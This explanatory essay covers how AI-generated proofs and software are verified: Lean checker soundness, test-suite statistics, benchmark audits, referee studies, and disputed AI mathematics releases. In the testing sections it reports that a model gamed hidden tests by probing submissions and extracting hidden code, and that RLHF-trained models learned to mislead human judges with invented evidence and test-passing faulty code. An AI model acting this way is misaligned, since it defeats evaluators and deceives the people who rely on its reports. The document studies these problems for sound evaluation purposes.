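Two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem, but reports disagree about which two. ENTER.CO names nanoda and con-leche, while Mint, which draws on the joint statement, names con-leche and con-ron. Mint is almost certainly right, since nanoda had accepted the false Collatz disproof only four months earlier. ENTER.CO may have confused the verified checkers with the two that Sutherland had run on the whole export.

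Mario Carneiro began a similar project earlier for lean4lean, a checker written in Lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes proofs that parts of the checker, but not all of it, are correct.

A soundness proof for a Lean checker has to get around a famous obstacle. Suppose a checker C takes a proof d and a statement φ. It is sound if, for every d and φ,

$$C(d, \varphi)\ \text{accepts} \;\Longrightarrow\; \varphi\ \text{is true}.$$

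Let φ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Because φ is false, a sound checker never accepts a proof of it. If C also accepts every proof that Lean's rules allow, then those rules can never lead to a contradiction, so a proof that C is sound would also prove that Lean's logic is consistent.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. So if Lean's logic is consistent, nobody can use it alone to prove that a checker for all of Lean is sound. If it is inconsistent, such a proof exists but is worthless, because the logic can prove anything.

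There are three ways around this:

- **Assume more.** The proof can use an axiom that Lean doesn't have. For example, Carneiro relates Lean's consistency to the usual axioms of set theory plus the existence of "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that the ordinary ways of building sets can't reach them from below.
- **Prove less.** The theorem can say only that the checker follows Lean's rules. This excludes programming errors such as the one in July, but not a flaw in the rules.
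- **Accept less.** The checker can refuse some valid proofs. Lean arranges its types in an endless series of levels, and Lean with more levels can prove that a version with fewer levels is consistent. Since any single proof uses only a limited number of levels, a checker with a high enough limit could handle almost everything people write.

Mint reports that the soundness proofs address possible flaws in Lean's underlying logic. Proving only that the checkers follow the rules wouldn't address such flaws, so the soundness proofs presumably rely on an extra assumption or a restricted logic. Con-leche and con-ron reject some valid proofs in public tests, but at least two of those rejections seem related to how the export file numbers its entries, so they aren't good evidence for a restricted logic.

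A soundness proof also assumes that the computer runs the program as written. Con-leche is written in Lean, so a proof about its logical definition doesn't cover the compiled code or the runtime. The error behind the false Fermat proof was in compiled code, and fuzzing lean-zip found a memory error in the runtime. Con-ron is written in Rust, so a proof about it needs a formal account of what Rust code does, and the user has to trust the Rust compiler. Running both checkers is still worthwhile when each has a soundness proof, because one compiler error is unlikely to affect both in the same way.

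Somebody also has to check the soundness proof, usually with another Lean checker, and an error in that checker could let a false proof through. Checking the same proof with several checkers reduces this risk. The error would have to affect all of them, and con-leche would also have to contain a real bug that the false proof had ruled out.

### How independent the checkers are

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs checkers on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. In February 2026, Breitner (2026), who helps run the site, counted five checkers, three of them complete. By late November, the site listed 36 entries in more than a dozen languages, including COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX.

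The table shows how the checkers that examined the Riemann proof did on the Arena's tests.

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected, out of 97 | Valid proofs accepted, out of 150 | Proved sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 97 | 150 | No |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148, declined 2 | No |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 | 143, rejected 7 | In part |
| con-leche | Lean | 94, declined 3 | 144, declined 6 | Yes |
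| con-ron | Rust | 94, declined 3 | 144, declined 6 | Yes |

None of the five accepted an invalid proof. Lean4lean rejected seven valid ones, which makes it incomplete but doesn't affect its soundness. Some other entries are less reliable, and one written in Fortran accepted six of the invalid proofs. Good scores are also easier to get on known errors than on new ones, because authors can download most of the tests and fix their checkers until they pass.

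Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that checking with kernels in several programming languages works because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This depends on how people wrote the kernels, since translating one into another language removes only the mistakes that come from the language, not those in the reasoning. Lean4lean is in a different language from the official kernel, but it had the same bug in July because Carneiro had carried over that part of the official kernel's design.

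The 36 entries therefore represent far fewer independent attempts. Several are versions of one program for different platforms, and the Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a checker that started as a copy of nanoda. Con-leche and con-ron probably share a design, since they have similar names and identical scores in the table. On this reading, the five checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof come from about three separate lines of work: the official kernel with lean4lean, nanoda, and con-leche with con-ron.

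Three lines still offer good protection, since a wrong proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to get past all of them, after the summer's corrections and despite two soundness proofs. The proof also doesn't look like an exploit. A bug that makes a checker accept a contradiction lets any theorem be proved in a few lines, as in the false Fermat proof, so a system that had found one would have had little reason to write 17 million lines. A long proof could still contain such a trick, but mathematician Daniel Litt's judgment, quoted by ENTER.CO, that the result is "exceedingly likely to be correct" seems justified.

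All the checkers aim to implement the same logic, so writing more of them can't protect against a flaw in that logic. If its rules allowed a contradiction, even a perfect checker would accept the proof of it. The checkers' authors also don't agree on every detail of the logic. The Arena has 30 corner cases with no expected outcome, and on many of them some checkers accept a proof that others reject. According to the Arena, these cases are not known to affect soundness and rarely matter in practice.

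## What passing a test suite shows

Most programs have no formal proof of correctness, so programmers usually check them by running tests. A test for a sorting program might supply the list [5, 2, 2, 5] and require the output [2, 2, 5, 5]. A test suite is a collection of such tests, each covering one small piece of the specification. Since a program can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, even a large suite checks only a sample of what the specification requires.

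### How much a clean run shows

Suppose a program gives the wrong result on one input in 10,000, and a tester runs it on 1,000 random inputs. Each input has a 99.99% chance of missing the fault. The chance that all of them miss it is

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905,$$

so the faulty program passes the whole suite about 90% of the time. The tester would need about 30,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of finding the fault.

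Testers don't normally know the failure rate and have to estimate it from the results. If a program fails on a share p of all inputs, it passes n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a program passes n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 3/n of inputs. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, meaning that a program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. With that bound, a program that runs a million times a day could fail 3,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

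The rule works only if the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive. For example, if users sort long lists, passing a thousand tests on short lists shows little about whether the program will work for them.

Tests that programmers write by hand can be much better than random ones at finding particular faults. For example, only 24 of the roughly 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible request sizes trigger the memory bug in Lean's runtime by making the sum overflow. Random sizes would practically never reveal it, but a tester who always tries the largest possible value would trigger it on the first attempt. However, when handwritten tests all pass, there is no formula for calculating a failure rate from that result.

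### Programs fitted to the tests

The bound of 3/n also assumes that the tests had no influence on the program. A solver who has seen the tests can write a program that looks up each test input in a table and returns the expected output. That program passes all 1,000 tests but may fail on every other input.

Repeated attempts can do something similar even if the solver never sees the tests. Suppose an AI system writes programs that each fail on 5% of inputs, with unrelated faults, and the suite has 100 random tests. A single program passes with probability 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. If the system submits 1,000 programs, the chance that at least one passes is

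$$1 - (1 - 0.0059)^{1000} \approx 99.7\%.$$

A program can pass 100 tests without a failure and still fail on 5% of inputs. In that case, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, which is below the true rate.

The user can correct for this by counting the attempts. If the solver makes k attempts and learns nothing from each failure except that it failed, the chance that any program with a failure rate of at least p passes all n tests is at most k(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about (3 + ln k)/n, which is 10% for 1,000 attempts and 100 tests. The correction doesn't work for a model that has trained against the tests, because training can involve a huge number of attempts and the model learns from each one.

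In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura uses the C compiler that AI agents built at Anthropic as an example of a program fitted to its tests. He says that it "will not generalize", but he gives no examples of the fixed values it supposedly contains. It can also compile Linux and several large database programs, so his claim seems too strong for the whole compiler, though parts of it may well work only on the tests.

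An AI system can also interfere with the test itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

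METR summarizes a model's results as a *time horizon*. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains, this is not how long the model can run, but how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how one counts the cheating:

| Treatment of a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
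|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method is to count cheating attempts as failures, but the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several long tasks, and the suite had few of those. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

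METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers reliable. All three also depend on METR noticing the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as a success. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the report before publication, although METR says it didn't change any conclusions in response.

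### Tests that reject correct solutions

Failing a test suite can be misleading too. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives an issue description and the project's code from before a programmer fixed the issue. The tests come from the programmer's pull request. Some fail until the issue is fixed, and others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model has to pass them all without seeing them.

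OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, at least 59.4% of which had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. At least six engineers examined each problem. Three experts had already reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it in 2024.

This figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. A capable model will keep failing a problem whose tests reject correct solutions, so flawed problems were probably more common in this group than in the whole set. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of all 500, but the full share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the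 set was flawed, partly because the projects had accepted all the original fixes. However, a good fix can come with tests that other good fixes would fail.

The engineers found that 35.5% of the audited problems had tests that were too narrow: they required details of one solution. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the description. A programmer who fixes the issue but gives the function another name will fail the tests.

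Another 18.8% had tests that checked for things not in the description. One original pull request fixed three issues with a mathematical function. The benchmark describes only the third but tests for all three, so models often fix the described issue and still fail.

It is suspicious when a model passes tests that require something the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so this material must have been in their training data.

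The audit provides much less evidence about tests that accept wrong solutions. Models would tend to pass those tests, so most of the problems with such tests would be among the 362 that OpenAI left out.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that one too. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the set) to be broken. In a separate review, with five engineers for each task, the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Unlike the figure from the earlier audit, this estimate applies to the full public set, but it counts the 445 unflagged tasks as sound.

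This audit looked for tests that were too easy to pass. Engineers chose this as the main defect in 9.4% of all tasks, and AI agents chose it in 4.1%. The scores also suggest that models passed tasks they shouldn't have. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but the engineers left only 482 after ruling out the broken ones. It must therefore have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken. Some of those probably had weak tests. For others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

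### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even fair tests may not cover everything that the people responsible for a project care about. To examine this, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes that addressed 95 issues. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and most had passed the tests.

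The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged (added to their code), and would have merged only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this 68% to get its score, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers would have merged 34% of its changes.

Even with this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR estimates that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

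The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes:

- The change didn't fix the issue properly.
- It broke other code.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's standards.

The first two reasons show that code can pass the tests and still be wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases in which its code passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. The third reason, poor code quality, doesn't mean the program gives wrong results, but it can make the code harder to understand and change later.

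Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon on these problems of about 50 minutes when measured by the tests, but only about eight minutes when measured by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and can revise. The models are also old now. The study found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the test scores, but this depended on which models METR included.

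The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a good change. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR's sample was small and not random, while OpenAI chose problems that were especially likely to have such tests.

A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two other projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and considered none of them ready to merge. One of the four lacked part of the main functionality, and all four had inadequate tests of their own. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken.

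Maintainers can miss faults too. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, for instance, about 15% of the agents' would.

This doesn't necessarily mean that agents write worse code than people would for the same task, because people may give agents different kinds of work than they do themselves. About 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the agent that made the change, so people may also fix small problems more readily when an agent can do it.

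### Hidden tests and tests written by AI

Hiding the tests prevents a solver from copying answers from them, but the solver may still get the answers another way. The tests in SWE-bench Verified were hidden from the models during the task, which didn't help when a model had already seen the original fix in training. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the human solution online, and METR had to exclude those attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden information from the test environment itself. Evaluators therefore have to use unpublished problems, restrict internet access and keep the tests where the solver can't reach them.

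Saving some tests until the end also helps. A user who has selected one program from 1,000 attempts can run 100 new random tests on it. A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 0.6% chance of passing all of them, because they played no part in the selection. But if the user sends a failing program back and reuses those tests on the next version, the tests are no longer new.

AI systems can write tests much faster than people, but a system that writes both the code and the tests may make the same mistake in both. For example, if it misunderstands a request to remove duplicates, its tests will require the wrong output and its program will pass them.

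*Mutation testing* checks a test suite by automatically making small deliberate errors in the code and counting how many the tests catch. If a sorting program still passes after the line that handles duplicates is removed, the suite needs another test. Lahiri describes a similar method for finding weak specifications by altering correct outputs. Mutation testing can reveal that tests are missing, but not that existing tests require the wrong thing.

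AI systems are already useful for finding faulty tests. On SWE-bench Pro, AI agents identified fewer broken tasks than engineers did, but their diagnoses at least partly matched in 74% of the cases the agents flagged. Designing good tests from scratch seems harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. That task is much more open-ended than testing a single function, so the result doesn't show that AI-written tests for ordinary code are useless.

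### Property-based testing and fuzzing

In *property-based testing*, a programmer writes down a condition that should hold for every input, and a computer generates inputs to try. For a sorting program, the condition is that the output is in order and is a permutation of the input. GenProg's program, which returned an empty list, would fail on the first nonempty input. When an input fails, many tools search for a simpler one that also fails, so the programmer might see [0, 0] instead of a list of 50 numbers.

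A program can't pass by memorizing answers if the inputs are new each time. De Moura says property-based testing would probably catch the fixed values in the C compiler. Testers could, for example, generate random C programs, compile each one with both this compiler and an established one, and check whether the results match. They wouldn't need a complete specification of C, but they would miss any mistake that both compilers make.

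How well the method works depends on how the computer chooses its inputs. Suppose a sorting program drops duplicates, and the computer tests it on lists of ten random numbers between 1 and 1,000,000. A list has 45 pairs of numbers, and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching. The chance that a list contains a duplicate is about 0.0045%, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 lists does is about 4%. If the numbers are between 1 and 10 instead, more than 99.9% of lists contain a duplicate, so the first test will almost certainly find the fault.

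As with a proof, the programmer has to choose a strong enough condition to test. For example, a compression program that returned its input unchanged would pass a test based on the lean-zip theorem.

Fuzzing, the method that exposed the bugs in lean-zip and Lean's runtime, usually checks only that a program doesn't crash or misuse memory, so testers can use it on almost any program without writing a specification. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter them further, which lets them find unusual cases that purely random inputs would miss. But a sorting program that always returns an empty list never crashes, so ordinary fuzzing would not detect the error.

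A clean result from fuzzing is hard to interpret. In the lean-zip experiment, the fuzzers ran the code almost 106 million times without finding a memory error in lean-zip itself. The rule of three can't be used to turn this into a failure rate of at most one in 35 million, because the inputs were not a random sample of the files people compress. The fuzzers altered them deliberately to cause failures. An attacker's files wouldn't be a random sample either.

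### Reviewing a sample

People can also review a random sample of solutions that passed the tests. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. METR's study with maintainers was a review of this kind, and it found code quality problems that the benchmark's tests weren't designed to detect.

A sample gives a good estimate of how reliable an AI system is overall. If reviewers accept 50 out of 100 randomly chosen solutions, the acceptance rate for all of them is probably between 40% and 60%. If reviewers find no serious faults in 60 solutions, up to 5% of the rest could still have one, by the rule of three. These estimates may be enough to decide whether to use the system for low-risk work, but they don't show which unreviewed solutions are faulty.

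Reviewers also make mistakes and disagree about what is acceptable. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected almost a third of the human-written changes their projects had already merged, so someone who relies on a sample should have several people review some of the same solutions. Large projects may have trouble finding time for this. In a survey described in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026), 64% of maintainers of large projects said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer.

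## What happens when a solution is too long or obscure for people to audit

Reviewing a sample of an AI system's work shows little if the reviewers can't recognize a wrong solution. Mathematicians had this difficulty long before AI. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal spheres can't be packed more densely than in the pyramids grocers make with oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for four years, then reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all of it.

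Hales decided to have a computer check the proof instead. According to The Indian Express, he estimates the work of formalizing it at about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

Referees do find serious errors. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts how one found a flaw in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles needed another year to repair it. But Hales's referees had to rule out every possible faulty step, not just find one.

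### Wrong answers that win approval

Neither case shows how often reviewers miss errors. To measure that, researchers need solutions they already know are right or wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such solutions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model by rewarding it for answers people approve of. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a text or written a correct program.

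The training made the models no better at the tasks, but it raised the share of their wrong solutions that participants accepted by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests participants tried.

The training rewarded approval, so a convincing wrong answer was rewarded as much as a right one. The participants had little time and the models are old now, so the effect could be larger or smaller today. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, training only for right answers also made solutions harder to judge, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

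Reviewers also can no longer rely on poor writing to spot bad proofs. Terence Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, "but AI has broken that signal." Referees could once put aside many bad proofs after a page or two, but a wrong proof may now be as well written as a right one, so they have to follow the argument to tell whether it is correct.

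### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tested AI systems on research problems that no model could have seen. *First Proof* (2026) contains ten questions from their own work, whose answers they had found but not published. They posted the encrypted answers online and gave the public about a week to try the problems.

According to The Sociable, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced a proof for each of the ten problems and were confident in all of them, but experts upheld only two. Anyone who relied on the models' confidence would have accepted eight wrong proofs. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models.

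Even the correct proofs left some questions open. Both of the organizers' test systems solved the tenth problem. Its author writes in Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that the systems used a published technique missing from the author's own solution. Neither system cited a source, so the author's only evidence of where the technique came from was the similarity between the two systems' solutions.

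OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the problems and posted attempts at all ten on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at least six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the number to five because the attempt at problem 2 now seemed to be wrong. OpenAI had consulted experts before making the first claim but still misjudged one of the six.

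People had also helped the model more than the problems' authors intended. OpenAI says its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry approaches that had looked promising, asked it to clarify some steps after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. The company called the process a "fast sprint" and said it was not a properly controlled evaluation.

The AI systems that took part solved at least six of the ten problems between them, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. But the organizers had no formal grading process and found some of the submitted solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

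### What the referees found

For the next round, in June, the organizers recruited 30 specialists as referees, three for each of ten new problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the referees met for two days to grade 39 proofs by four AI systems. Each proof was at most 12 pages long and had two or three referees, who didn't know which system had written it.

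The referees could rate a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. If they were unsure how serious a mathematical error was, the organizers told them to treat the revision as minor if they were so confident a specialist could fix the error that nobody would need to check the fix.

On seven of the ten problems, at least one system earned one of the top two ratings. One proof, about an equation for heat flow with random disturbances, used an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. On one geometry problem, no system made substantial progress.

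The referees kept finding proofs that covered the routine steps in meticulous detail and the hardest ones only briefly. In some proofs, a key claim rested on "standard arguments" or on cited papers that didn't contain the result. This makes a reviewer's work harder, because most of the text covers steps that a specialist could have filled in, and the steps most likely to be wrong get the least explanation.

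Specialists also disagreed about many of the proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to build a test for AI graders. It left out one system, whose proofs each contained many errors, and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed. Only 16 of the 29 or 30 proofs by the other three systems remained, and 3 of those were correct. Some of the disagreements may have been between neighboring ratings, but a single referee's verdict on a 12-page AI proof is still weaker evidence than it might seem.

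The exercise can't show how many errors all the referees missed. Nobody had planted errors or formally verified the proofs, so the organizers had nothing more reliable to compare the referees' verdicts with.

The third round, whose results came out on 14 October, gave solvers a reason not to waste referees' time. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains, a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank or an honest partial result scored zero for correctness. If a right proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a solver that is right with probability p can expect

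$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

points from submitting, so it gains only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

A system called Siege, based on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted proofs for only five of the ten problems, and three were correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that, among the other systems, ProofCouncil got nine right, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four and Humanize none. The problems and the scoring had both changed since June, so these numbers don't show how much AI systems had improved. A system that answers only half the problems may be more useful to a referee than one that presents ten proofs as correct when only two are.

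### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They belong to 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. (Understanding AI gives the number of results as 706, presumably because it counted differently.)

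OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so fewer than one in ten led to a published family. The company chose the results it considered significant enough, and its advisory group of mathematicians did not endorse them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

The Indian Express reports that 300 of the main results, or about 42%, had Lean proofs, so readers don't have to rely only on the company's judgment for those. But as with the Navier–Stokes paper, a Lean proof of the main result doesn't confirm that the manuscript uses the same argument.

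The first withdrawals came the next day. A sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript, and two others depended on the same construction, so OpenAI withdrew all three. Zvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that this group had no Lean proofs. Another 14 manuscripts needed revisions to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs, according to Techno-Science (2026).

The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three of 722 manuscripts) is a poor guide to how many are wrong, because experts could have read very few of them in a day. OpenAI said that the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. It promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, so readers can at least see what has changed.

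First Proof's 30 referees needed two days for 39 proofs, or about a day and a half of one specialist's time per proof. At that rate, reading the remaining 719 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of specialists' time. The true figure could easily be higher, because referees chosen for ten problems would not have the right expertise for 372 families.

Some readers gave up quickly. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) about a senior colleague who found one of his favorite problems among those OpenAI claimed to have solved. He said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and got a response calling at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". Such a response is unlikely to encourage anyone to spend weeks on the paper, but it isn't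 good evidence of an error, because a model may respond that way to any claim to have solved a famous problem.

Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist in Delhi, told The Indian Express that she objects to releasing a "deluge of unverified proofs" and expecting researchers to check them painstakingly without pay. An average result took about three hours of computing with ChatGPT Pro, so OpenAI can produce another manuscript with far less effort than mathematicians need to read one.

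One of the best-known claims in the release is that the zeta function has no zeros whose real part is greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so since November people have been able to assess the claim without relying on the manuscript that made it. The manuscript's argument could still contain a mistake.

A proof checker can't verify how a proof was produced, because a correct proof would look the same if people had guided the model. OpenAI said that a single AI agent had produced nearly every paper in response to a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT says people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results.

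Checking whether a solution credits earlier ideas also takes expert readers. According to Scientific American, specialists worked through a paper of nearly 250 pages that OpenAI published in August and found that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. First Proof's referees had found in June that several AI solutions to one problem borrowed terms and even labels from the problem author's earlier paper without citing it.

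### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced another proof, this one about Yang–Mills theory, but didn't publish it. Yang–Mills theory is the set of equations physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. One of the Millennium problems asks mathematicians to show that the theory exists, meaning that one can define it exactly without contradictions or simplifying approximations. It also asks them to show that the theory has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part.

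*Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on Peter Woit's blog, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model wrote the proof on 9 September and that OpenAI finished a Lean version on 16 October. The company then gave the 1,147-page text to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists led by David Gross. According to Hindustan Times, the committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. OpenAI's mathematics advisory group called for the proof to be released immediately.

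On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. In the two weeks since the announcement, it had confirmed that the Lean statement corresponded to the problem, which Lean can't check, and had relied on Lean for the rest of the review. It also published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages.

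That is a sensible way to divide the work, but it depends heavily on the comparison of the statements. Woit, a sharp critic of the project, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved a kind of existence that the official problem excludes. Mathematicians try to construct the theory as the limit of better and better approximations. A *compactness* argument can show that some sequence of approximations has a limit, but it may reveal little about that limit. For example, any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains an infinite sublist that closes in on some number, but we can't work out which number from this general fact alone.

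In the official description, Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten say that such an argument doesn't count unless other methods establish properties of the limit. Woit says OpenAI hasn't established them. But Jaffe was on the committee that accepted the result, and Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone", though that doesn't mean it meets every condition of the problem. The dispute is about what the theorem says, so specialists should be able to settle it by comparing the Lean statement with the official description, without reading the long proof.

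Keeping the text secret made this harder. About a month after the announcement, the committee released the 1,147 pages, citing the controversy over withholding them. It defended the delay by saying it had a responsibility to check an important claim carefully before distributing it. Woit replies in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had already publicized the claim, so the delay only kept other people from challenging it. His reply is convincing because the committee's public verdict rested mainly on the Lean code, and outsiders could have examined the text at the same time.

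The text also covers two more ambitious theories. One describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together. OpenAI called the other a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the standard theory of particle physics. Woit calls the committee's assessments of both highly incomplete. He also says the second theory can't complete the Standard Model because it has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in that model.

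### More code than people can read

Software teams have a similar problem with smaller pieces of work that arrive daily. In July 2026 He and colleagues reported that pull requests per developer had risen to 2.09 times the baseline. If developers review one another's pull requests and spend the same total time on review as before, each pull request gets about 48% as much time as it used to. Giving each one as much time as before would take more than twice as many hours.

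Skimming can't replace a full audit. Experienced readers can skim a familiar colleague's code because they know which mistakes that person tends to make. The participants in Wen and colleagues' experiment had only a few minutes per program, and the trained models' programs had fewer of the obvious faults that people look for.

Porting a program means rewriting it in another language or for another kind of system. The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, came to 535,496 lines in 11 days. Someone who read 500 lines an hour for eight hours a day would need 134 working days to read it once.

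Developers can also check a port without reading its code, by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results, though this has the usual limits of testing. A new product of the same length would be much harder to check because there is no old version to compare it with.

Besides finding faults, reviewers who read the code learn how it works, which they need to know when they change it later or repair it in an emergency. If the team relies entirely on tests or proofs, the program may be correct when it arrives, but nobody will know how to modify it. An AI system could make the changes too, but then the team depends on it for explanations as well as code.

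### Certainty without understanding

In mathematics, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example of a solution that people have certified but don't understand. Even Levent Alpöge admits that it uses methods from outside his field that he hasn't fully understood. According to Head Topics, he says that he set the direction of the research, but that by the final stage Claude's mathematical ability was far beyond his own.

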